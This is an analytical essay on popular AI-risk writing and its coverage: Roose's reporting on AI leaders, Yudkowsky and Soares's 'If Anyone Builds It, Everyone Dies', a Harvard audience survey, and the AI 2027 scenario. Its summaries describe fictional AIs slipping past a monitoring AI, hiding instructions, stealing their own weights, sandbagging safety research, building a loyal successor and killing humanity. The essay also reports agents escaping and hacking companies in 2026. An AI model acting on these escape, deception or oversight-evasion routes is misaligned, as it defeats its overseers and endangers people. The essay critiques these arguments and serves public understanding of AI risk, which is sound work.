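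Radio and television interviews also introduced Roose's book to people who would never read it. They included CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026), Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026) and NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026). The table compares VandeHei's article with the four broadcasters' headlines and opening lines.

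| | Motives | Feuds | Danger | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VandeHei | Fear of reckless rivals, ambition, love of science | Amodei, Musk and others loathe Altman | AGI is like an atomic bomb | One, treated as a mistake |
| CBS News | None | None | AI agents are defying their creators | None |
| Here & Now | None | Feuds drive the race | Rogue AI could escape and kill everyone | None |
| KQED | AGI is researchers' "holy grail" | None | AGI is also the source of their "biggest fears" | None |
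| NPR | The pursuit is "quasi-religious" | Executives have fought over the danger for a decade | Rogue AI could escape | None |

The coverage kept more of the danger than VandeHei's article alone would suggest. Roose's book appeared after a series of reports about AI agents disobeying people, which gave broadcasters a reason to bring up the danger. But the coverage left out the reasoning. None of the five explains why an AI system would want to escape, or why its makers might be unable to stop it. People who listened to a whole interview probably heard more, but many others would have seen only the headline.

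The only remedy appears in VandeHei's portrait of Hassabis. He writes that Hassabis "literally thought" scientists and world leaders would govern the laboratory that developed modern AI, and that the public would see the results only once the big problems were solved. VandeHei presents this as something Hassabis got wrong. It was wrong as a forecast, but it was also a proposal that a reader could still think is good.

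A CBS News headline quoted Roose as saying "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths", and someone who read no further could not tell whether he meant the machines or the people who run the companies. KQED said that AI can find a recipe, whereas AGI can write its own, draft a contract and drive a car. Chatbots have written recipes and drafted contracts for years, so a listener who accepted that definition might conclude that AGI had mostly arrived and was nothing to fear.

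NPR's listeners ought to know, too, that Roose has left the *New York Times* and now co-hosts *Machine Gods*, a podcast about AI made in partnership with NPR.

### Why write about the people in charge?

One good reason to tell the story through leaders is that very few people make the decisions. David Pierce of The Verge praised Roose for showing how "a few executives, and the relationships between them" determined so much. Pichai's refusal to let DeepMind become a separate company mattered a great deal, but no legislature or court took part in it, so a writer who covered only laws would have had almost nothing to say about it.

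A leader's character matters more when rules are weak. If no law requires a company to test its models and publish the results, the chief executive's caution may be the only reason the tests happen.

A leader's character is also evidence, because outsiders usually cannot inspect an unreleased model and must decide whether to believe what the company tells them about it. Knowing whether the person in charge has misled people before helps them decide. The *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman in April 2026 that provides such evidence. Its reporters discussed it in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz's *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare. The article describes how Altman sells OpenAI's products to regulators and world leaders as well as to investors. A politician deciding whether to accept a company's voluntary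 promises needs this kind of information.

People also pay attention to stories about leaders. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said he was heartened by how far the article about Altman had "broken through". His interviewer thought it validated feelings that many people had long had about Altman. If so, it may have given Altman's critics better evidence without changing many minds.

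### What this kind of story leaves out

The *New Yorker* article had the headline "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" The question gets the attention, but the statement before it is more alarming. If one man may control everyone's future, people have a problem even if he is honest, because he could change his mind, make a mistake, or lose his job to someone worse. Readers who answer "no" to the question will want a better man in charge, while those who focus on the statement will want a law or an agreement that keeps anyone from having so much power.

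Hassabis is a useful example because so many people trust him. He thought about safety from the start, and he tried several times to put limits on his own company that would hold even if his good intentions didn't. All of those attempts failed. A reader who finishes *The Infinity Machine* thinking that the right man is in charge has missed why he wanted those limits.

Another objection is that stories about leaders make the race look inevitable, as if such ambitious men were bound to compete. The LessWrong reviewer thinks Mallaby leans towards this view, and disagrees with it. Mallaby treats competition with China as one reason it was so hard to slow the American companies down, but the reviewer points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have signed nuclear weapons treaties. Much of the book also suggests that Musk and Altman started the race for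 reasons unrelated to China.

Mallaby's details make the race look less inevitable. Musk was angry that DeepMind had rejected his offer to buy it. He had also quarrelled at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. If those events had gone differently, the race might have started later, and a few more years of safety research could have been valuable. It probably would have started eventually, since AI was improving and looked likely to make someone very rich.

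The sense of inevitability is stronger in the summaries. VandeHei gives each man a fixed character and leaves out the role of chance. Roose's publisher describes officials facing a technology that is "improving too fast to understand, let alone regulate". The Wire says the race became essentially ungovernable once the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that there were more than two or three serious competitors. But governments regulate aircraft, medicines and banks, which have many competing suppliers in many countries. Regulating AGI may be harder, but the number of competitors does not make it impossible.

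### The decision to release ChatGPT

According to the LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had built a similar chatbot but kept it private. OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT first after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot.

Part of this is due to the leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar technology and faced the same lack of rules, but Anthropic waited and OpenAI did not, so the law cannot explain the difference. Anthropic may have waited for reasons other than caution, but OpenAI still chose to act on a rumour without finding out whether it was true. The feuds may have mattered too. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after disagreements with its leaders, and people who distrust each other are less likely to call and ask about a rumour.

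Rules could have changed the outcome even with the same people in charge. If a rule had required companies to announce major releases a month ahead, OpenAI would have seen that Anthropic had announced nothing. OpenAI's board could have asked why the company was in a hurry, but its directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

The leaders' characters explain much less about what happened next. Mallaby writes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Anthropic released its chatbot, and Hassabis, who had wanted one careful laboratory, began talking about the competition in terms of tanks. Bostrom had argued that machines with very different goals would have reason to take many of the same steps, and this seems to be true of chief executives too. VandeHei's survivalist, seller and scientist want different things, but each needs the most capable model,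 and replacing any one of them would leave the other two racing.

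## A book-length case for stopping: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

If a new chief executive would only rejoin the race, the alternative is to stop everyone at once, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue for in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide ban in *Time* two years earlier. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. The "anyone" in their title includes the most careful company as well as the most reckless, so in their view Altman's honesty and Hassabis's wisdom hardly matter.

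*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids the term AGI because people disagree so much about what it means, according to Kraus (2025) in a Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The book discusses superintelligence instead, without saying when it will arrive. It predicts that someone will build superintelligence unless governments intervene, because companies are trying to, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics limits intelligence to brains. If anyone builds it with methods "remotely like current techniques", the book predicts that every person on Earth will die.

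### AI systems are grown, not designed

A programmer can look for the line of code that causes a mistake in ordinary software, but language models have no such lines. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and run an automatic process that adjusts them for months until the model predicts text well. The engineers understand this process, but they can't work out from the weights how the model will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but can't read its character from its DNA.

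Critics tend to accept this description but dispute what follows from it. Researchers are getting better at finding out what happens inside a model, so they may spot a dangerous goal in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people may see what is wrong with a model and still not know how to fix it. That is true, but seeing the problem would at least give a company a reason to stop.

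Others point out that these systems are trained on human writing and may pick up human values from it. *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the book's website, accepts this but argues that it "doesn't help much". Its analogy is a million monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still won't produce it.

The comparison with monkeys assumes what it needs to prove. A language model, unlike a monkey, has read *Hamlet* and can discuss it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more convincing when it says that a model has learned facts about words like "love" and "friendship", since a con man can know those facts without feeling either.

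### Training does not fix what they want

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe how a system behaves, not what it feels. They would say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it protects its pieces, sets traps and wins. They expect training to produce systems that want things in this sense, because training rewards success and systems that keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles succeed more often. Companies are also deliberately building agents that pursue goals, because such agents are useful.

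*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI's goals probably won't be the ones the company intended, and its main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, yet their descendants use contraception. Selection also gave people a taste for sugar, which helped when food was scarce but now draws them to ice cream.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates how this could happen with AI through an invented chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version that *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Alexander, 2025) describes, a superintelligent Mink locks people in cages and makes them tell it how delightful the conversation is. In another, it prefers artificial partners to real ones, so it kills everybody and talks to those. In a third, certain meaningless strings of letters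 please it more than any conversation, much as opioids please people more than the things their brains evolved to enjoy. While Mink was still weak, it would tell its makers it wanted good chats with humans, which is another example of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

One objection is that companies have far more control than evolution did. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, an essay on LessWrong, compares training to breeding, where the breeder chooses the environment the animals grow up in. People who bred dogs to be friendly mostly got friendly dogs. Kraus adds that no engineer could pause evolution, check its progress and run clever tests.

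Yudkowsky and Soares reply that tests only work on AI that is too weak to kill the people testing it. A spacecraft that passes every test on Earth can still fail near Mars, where nobody can repair it. Methods that control a weak AI may fail in the same way on the first one strong enough to take over, and there would be no second attempt. (A dog breeder has it easier, because the dogs don't know what the breeder is looking for.)

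Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. If its abilities grow in small steps, engineers can learn from each slightly more dangerous system before they build the next, but if they jump, the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again. Kraus complains that the book never explains why there would be a clean break between systems that engineers can learn from and systems that allow no second try. Alexander, who has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about this, says he still doesn't understand their reasons.

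Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AI could help solve the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to do so would already be too dangerous to trust. They also claim on the website that people "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. This is one of their boldest claims, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. But answers are easiest to check when the question is exact, as in mathematics, and nobody has an exact definition of a safe superintelligence.

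### A superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. The machine could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons nobody had thought of.

Three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell a story about an AI called Sable. The company that made Sable runs it on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems, while a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. Sable drifts into a way of thinking that the smaller AI doesn't recognise, and decides to escape. It hides instructions in the version the company sells to the public. Copies of that version then steal Sable's weights, along with cryptocurrency to pay for computers to run them on.

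Sable can't kill everyone yet, because it needs people to keep the power stations running. It releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give it more and more computing power and let AI do the work of the sick. Once Sable no longer needs people, it kills them or lets its factories make the planet uninhabitable.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. People could have stopped Sable at each step, with better security at the AI company, stricter controls on biological laboratories, or cheap AI systems that read everything it writes. Kraus also argues that even a genius has to wait for experiments to run, and that there might be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more from each experiment and use the first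 ones to build faster laboratories. They also think people wouldn't know how to keep the other agents loyal, so the agents might cooperate with each other instead.

Alexander instead objects that Sable becomes dangerous overnight because of an invented technique for using many chips at once, which he thinks the authors added to make the story fit their theory. He also argues that every dramatic twist gives readers another chance to dismiss the whole idea as crazy. He would have preferred a duller story, in which companies hand control to AI because it is profitable. He had helped write such a story, AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge.

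In the book's story, an AI called Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". No catastrophe followed, so brilliance at mathematics does not cause one by itself. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies never claimed that it would, since its prediction is about machines that surpass people at almost everything.

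Events in the summer of 2026 were more awkward for their critics. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI admitted this only at the end of July, and only in part. Kraus had called it implausible that the world would fail to notice a rogue AI, and people did notice these agents, but not quickly.

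These events may also have changed how readers respond to the story. In September 2025, Alexander thought Sable belonged to an older and sillier kind of science fiction. A year later, in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, a review for the German Catholic news agency KNA, Linß (2026) found the story oppressively close to reality.

### So nobody should build it

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to sign a treaty banning further progress towards superintelligence. As Alexander describes it, inspectors would monitor every large collection of AI chips, and people without a licence might be allowed fewer than ten each. The treaty would also ban research into ways of training AI with fewer chips, since otherwise a small collection would eventually be enough to build superintelligence. If a country refused to comply, the others would ultimately bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear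 war. The ban would last for decades, during which scientists might find ways to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem.

Alexander thinks this is a reasonable response if the book is right about the danger. He is sure the major powers could enforce such a treaty if they agreed on it, because they have enforced arms control before. He wanted to know how those powers would come to agree, and felt he was instead listening to socialists discuss which jobs they would have after the revolution. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that politicians should say publicly that they would stop if other countries did, so that nobody has to go first, and that everyone else should vote, protest and talk to people.

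The case for a ban doesn't require the near certainty of the title. Kraus says the danger depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones could seize power, and how the world changes before then. If the pessimistic answer to each question has a probability of 50%, given pessimistic answers to the earlier ones, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. With 80% for each, it is 51%. Reaching 95%, the lower end of the range that Alexander attributes to MIRI, requires about 98% for each.

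Even the lowest of these figures would justify drastic measures, since few people would board a plane that had a 12.5% chance of crashing. But a ban lasting decades would also delay medicines and might start a war. Someone who puts the risk at 12.5% has to weigh those harms carefully, which someone at 95% hardly needs to do.

Some reviewers think the book doesn't justify any such number. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for the magazine *Reason*, says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and calls the argument a "daisy chain". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but say it offers too little evidence. These three have a stake in the answer, because their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

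It is hard to see what evidence anyone could have about superintelligence before it exists, and this is a problem for optimists too. Alexander argues that a sceptic who multiplies probabilities honestly will struggle to get the chance of catastrophe in the next decade below 5% or 10%. He may be overconfident, but his argument is a fair challenge to people who treat a lack of proof as a reason not to worry.

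### The bet on bluntness

While helping to distribute AI safety grants, Alexander asked MIRI what it offered that better-connected groups didn't, and it answered "moral clarity". He says most people in the field put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5%, 15% or 30%. They want companies to be more open and researchers to learn more, so that the world is better prepared when the danger becomes clearer. MIRI thinks these measures would do almost nothing to protect against the danger.

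Each side says what it believes, and each also thinks its own message is better publicity. The moderates want universities, companies and governments to keep listening to them. MIRI thinks the public is sick of careful phrasing and might act if someone spoke plainly. Yudkowsky defended this approach in a Semafor interview, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). He accepted that some people might be put off, but said somebody "just has to say what's actually happening".

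A blunt title is useful for a book that most people will never open. Anyone who hears of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* knows its prediction and can probably guess its remedy, whereas nobody could guess Bostrom's argument from the title *Superintelligence*. But the title can't convey the reasoning that connects the prediction to the remedy, and without that reasoning the prediction may sound like a slogan. Williams (2026) called the title hyperbolic in *Book review: If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies*, a post on an environmental blog, although the book says "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

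Chilson quoted that line but still overlooked the "if" in the title. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, which will inevitably kill everyone. Linß, who was much more sympathetic, also wrote that they consider the hostile takeover certain. They consider it certain *if* someone builds superintelligence, and they wrote the book to persuade people not to. A reader who misses the condition may conclude that there is no point in doing anything.

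Alexander's main criticism of the book's message concerns its proposal to enforce the treaty with airstrikes. Yudkowsky's opponents love to say that he wants to start a nuclear war, and they had seized on the same proposal in 2023. Alexander would have written only that the treaty should follow the usual practice in arms control. The book instead made the airstrikes hard to miss. This was honest, and a treaty without enforcement would achieve little, but it let critics discuss the bombs instead of the argument.

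When a writer sounds certain, people may also look up the writer's earlier predictions. In his *Guardian* review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Kraus, who used to work for an AI safety organisation, thought it premature of Yudkowsky to tell Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI.

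Before the book came out, some AI safety researchers predicted that it would not persuade thoughtful sceptics, because it would not address their actual objections. Others replied that it was for people who had never considered the question. Both may be right, but the choice of audience has a drawback, because a politician who finds the book alarming will probably ask an expert about it, and the expert may be one of those sceptics.

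Despite his complaints, Alexander recommended the book to ordinary readers and was unsure that his own caution was wiser. Years earlier, he had doubted that Yudkowsky should spend time writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets talented students who work on AI safety because of it. He also noted that more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion about AI are against it, so a book that told them they could stop it might find a receptive audience.

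The fan fiction is an encouraging precedent, but it succeeded by winning over a small number of unusually able people, whereas a treaty needs the support of governments and probably of millions of voters. People who dislike AI also don't necessarily fear that it will cause extinction, and warnings about extinction have done poorly in some tests of political messages. MIRI's bluntness could still help the moderates, since a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests looks modest next to a worldwide ban.

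### Selling the warning

MIRI announced the book in May 2025, four months before it went on sale, and asked supporters to order early. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* explained that bestseller lists count early orders together with first-week sales, so a burst of early buying can put a book on a list. MIRI also suggested buying copies as Christmas presents, writing Amazon reviews and making videos. It published discussion questions and offered to help reading groups, possibly with free copies. MIRI said the book had taken 18 months of mostly unseen work.

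The book also drew endorsements from an unlikely mix of people, including Yoshua Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Fiona Hill, a former senior official at the National Security Council. These endorsements give readers who suspect that the authors are cranks a good reason to reconsider.

But endorsing the book did not always mean agreeing with it. Hill wrote of a "chilling analysis" and an urgent plea to step back. Bengio called the book's scenario thought-provoking and said that exploring such possibilities helps to reveal risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, used his endorsement to say he doubted AI was on course to cause human extinction. Publishers also don't print replies from people who disliked a book. The list is therefore evidence that respectable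 people were willing to attach their names to an alarming title, which was unusual, but it is very little evidence about whether the title is true.

The interviews also crossed political lines. Roose profiled Yudkowsky in the *New York Times* and interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*, while Soares went on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. The *Atlantic* printed an edited excerpt from the second chapter. In February 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted a talk by Soares at the University of Texas at Austin (Aaronson, 2026). In September the left-leaning site Zeteo published Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, alongside an essay by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of such warnings.

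The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. Neither the newspaper's list nor MIRI's announcements give how many copies sold. A rank only compares a book's sales with those of other books that week, and a campaign that concentrates sales in one week will improve the rank more than it increases readership. The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* put it among the best books of 2025, so its appeal went beyond the authors' supporters.

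Many more people probably heard the argument in interviews than read the book. MIRI said at the end of 2025 that millions had watched the authors' appearances, and that several members of Congress, whom it didn't name, had said the book influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman showed his interest openly. Yudkowsky and his colleagues recall that he held the book up in Congress in January 2026, though such attention is still far from a treaty.

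The book also did not keep public attention on extinction by itself. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, which describes a 2026 interview with Soares, observes that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. By September, when Zeteo published its essays, researchers and executives were again warning that AI might kill everyone. The book was a year old by then, while the escaped agents were news, so the agents seem a likelier cause of the renewed warnings.

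### An hour at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard University, where the audience answered questions about the danger before and after hearing the argument. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as whether AI trained on human writing might be easier to align. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

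In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%. 129 people answered before the event and 113 answered afterwards. They could match the responses of 89 people who had answered both times.

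The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

The median exaggerates the change because the answer ranges were wide. Kestin and Soares counted everyone who chose 40–60% as 50%, and everyone who chose 60–80% as 70%. The median of 89 answers is the 45th, so it had to either stay the same or jump by 20 points. If 45 people are below 60% and 44 are above it, the median is 50%. If one person then moves from 59% to 61%, the median becomes 70%, though the other 88 people haven't changed their minds. The mean also uses the middle of each range, but one such switch would move it by only about 0.2 points, so its rise of about six points is the better summary.

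People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

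None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate of the risk after the talk, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's objections. A simpler explanation for the eight whose estimates didn't change is that they already knew the arguments. The experts' initial estimates weren't noticeably different from everyone else's, so the lack of change doesn't mean that they rejected the argument. Two people are too few to show that the talk made experts less worried.

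The pattern among newcomers is more convincing, but Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so someone who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose from 17% to 28%, and the increase was largest among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. It could equally be that an hour with a fluent speaker made a hard question feel easier.

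Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so this view had less room to shift. Afterward, 96% agreed, and strong agreement had risen from 73% to 85%. People who attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical even of Harvard. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, although the matched group included just four undergraduates.

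Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move either way. That figure uses the tendency that best fits the results, so it is the most favourable comparison. It makes chance an unlikely explanation for 29 people moving up and six moving down, but it doesn't show why they moved. They had just spent an hour with Soares and may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Forty people answered the first survey but have no matching second one, and if the unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the results would look stronger than they should.

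The study had no control group. An audience that heard a good speaker argue the opposite might have moved as far the other way, and organisers could test this by randomly assigning people to one talk or the other. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which the paper discloses, so an independent researcher should run the next one. Kestin and Soares report no later survey of the same people, so the six-point shift could have disappeared within days.

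## A dated scenario: AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which five writers published online in April 2025, is a story with two endings. It gives a date for nearly every step towards superintelligence, while Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive. The writers also published several research papers explaining the forecasts behind the story.

The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a rougher scenario that foresaw American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, so people had some reason to listen to him. His co-writers included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more entertaining. They worked through the story one period at a time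 and drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a multiplier to measure how much the AI speeds up this research. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain's researchers use AI to discover in one week what would otherwise have taken them a week and a half.

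| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes very well but needs close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Beats the best human coders | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

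The multiplier applies only to progress from better methods, which the AI Futures Project thinks account for about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which doesn't happen any faster in the story. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes AI improve only about five times as fast overall.

A post on reactions to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* answers an objection from the blogger Steve Newman, who thinks some part of the research won't speed up. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the remaining 10% took as long as before, the whole job would go only ten times faster. The post gives the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that by this stage AI would be better than people at every part of the work. Greenblatt accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the research. The pace of the scenario's later months depends largely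 on how much more a brilliant researcher can learn from the same chips, which nobody knows.

### The committee's vote

OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. It also trains Agent-4 to be honest, but can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and in September 2027 the tests show that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo about this and other warning signs. Someone leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain.

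The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Readers then choose between endings. In the ending the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor loyal to itself, which becomes the trusted adviser of most of the US government. The successor makes people rich, strikes a deal with China's AI against both countries' citizens, and eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon.

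In the other ending, the committee slows down, builds a trustworthy AI just in time, and reaches an agreement with China's weaker superintelligence. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they don't recommend either path as a plan.

Unlike the books about Altman and Hassabis, AI 2027 tells a story that doesn't depend on anyone's character, and OpenBrain's chief executive is unnamed. The story doesn't depend much on law either. Congress issues subpoenas, but ten people make the decision, and two of them could have reversed it by voting differently.

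### Why the story is easy to retell

AI 2027 is easier to retell than Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires a reader to remember why training might produce an AI with the wrong goals. A reader who has forgotten that reasoning can still recount the scenario's events, such as China stealing the AI in February and the committee voting in October. The scenario also resembles journalism, with approval ratings, spending figures and a newspaper headline, but it describes events that had not happened when it was written.

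The scenario's qualifications are harder to retell than its story. The AI Futures Project put many of them in boxes beside the narrative, including a warning that the forecasts get much more uncertain after 2026 and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but he thinks working out a specific one is useful even if it is unlikely. For example, a story with ten independent details, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of getting them all right.

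Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* says that "speculative fiction is dressed up as rigorous analysis". One of the forecasting methods does deserve suspicion. It extends a trend in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and allows each doubling to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 months. As Peter Johnson pointed out, the method therefore predicts superhuman AI within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start.

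Kokotajlo and his colleagues admitted that this part was quick and dirty and that they had relied more on a second method. They were also open about the uncertainty, calling their task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. But most readers can't check a forecasting model, and may trust a story more because it comes with one.

### Who read it

Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project. The visitor count does not show how many people read the full text, which runs to 71 pages. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative radio host Glenn Beck, and a YouTuber recapped the scenario page by page, so many people must have heard the story without opening the text.

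It also reached people in government. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, takes such scenarios seriously, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

Chinese writers covered the scenario within a day, but many left out China's role in it. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline that omitted DeepCent and the theft. Someone posted part of the Patel interview on the video site Bilibili, without the sections on the race with China and on AI with the wrong goals. The writers may have been protecting themselves from censors, although people in China could open the original website. These versions described the frightening technology but not the rivalry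 that, in the story, persuades the committee not to stop.

Most of the Chinese posts had tiny audiences in the first weeks. An extract on Bilibili, for example, had 844 views. The exception was a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which had about 155,000 views. Many commenters there objected to China's role as the villain, and some suspected the writers wanted to influence American policy.

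### A warning about AI or about China?

Vice President JD Vance is probably the scenario's most powerful known reader. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for an episode listed on Metacast as *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

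One critic argued online that people mostly read the scenario as a cautionary tale about competition with China, because the thriller plot overshadowed the material on safety. If Kokotajlo and his colleagues had wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, the critic wrote, they appeared to have "failed completely". Another reader replied that American officials had for a decade seen every new technology as a contest with China, so it was "an immensely positive outcome" that a vice president would treat a pause as even conceivable.

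The reply is right that *AI 2027* isn't needed to explain Vance's fear of China. But it gives him a little too much credit, since Douthat raised the idea of a pause and Vance only declined to rule it out. In a separate interview, he told Beck that the administration was going "full pedal to the metal", as Blaze Media reported in *'Full pedal to the metal'*. Neither interview shows what he believed before he read the scenario, and one politician's remarks can't show how most readers took it.

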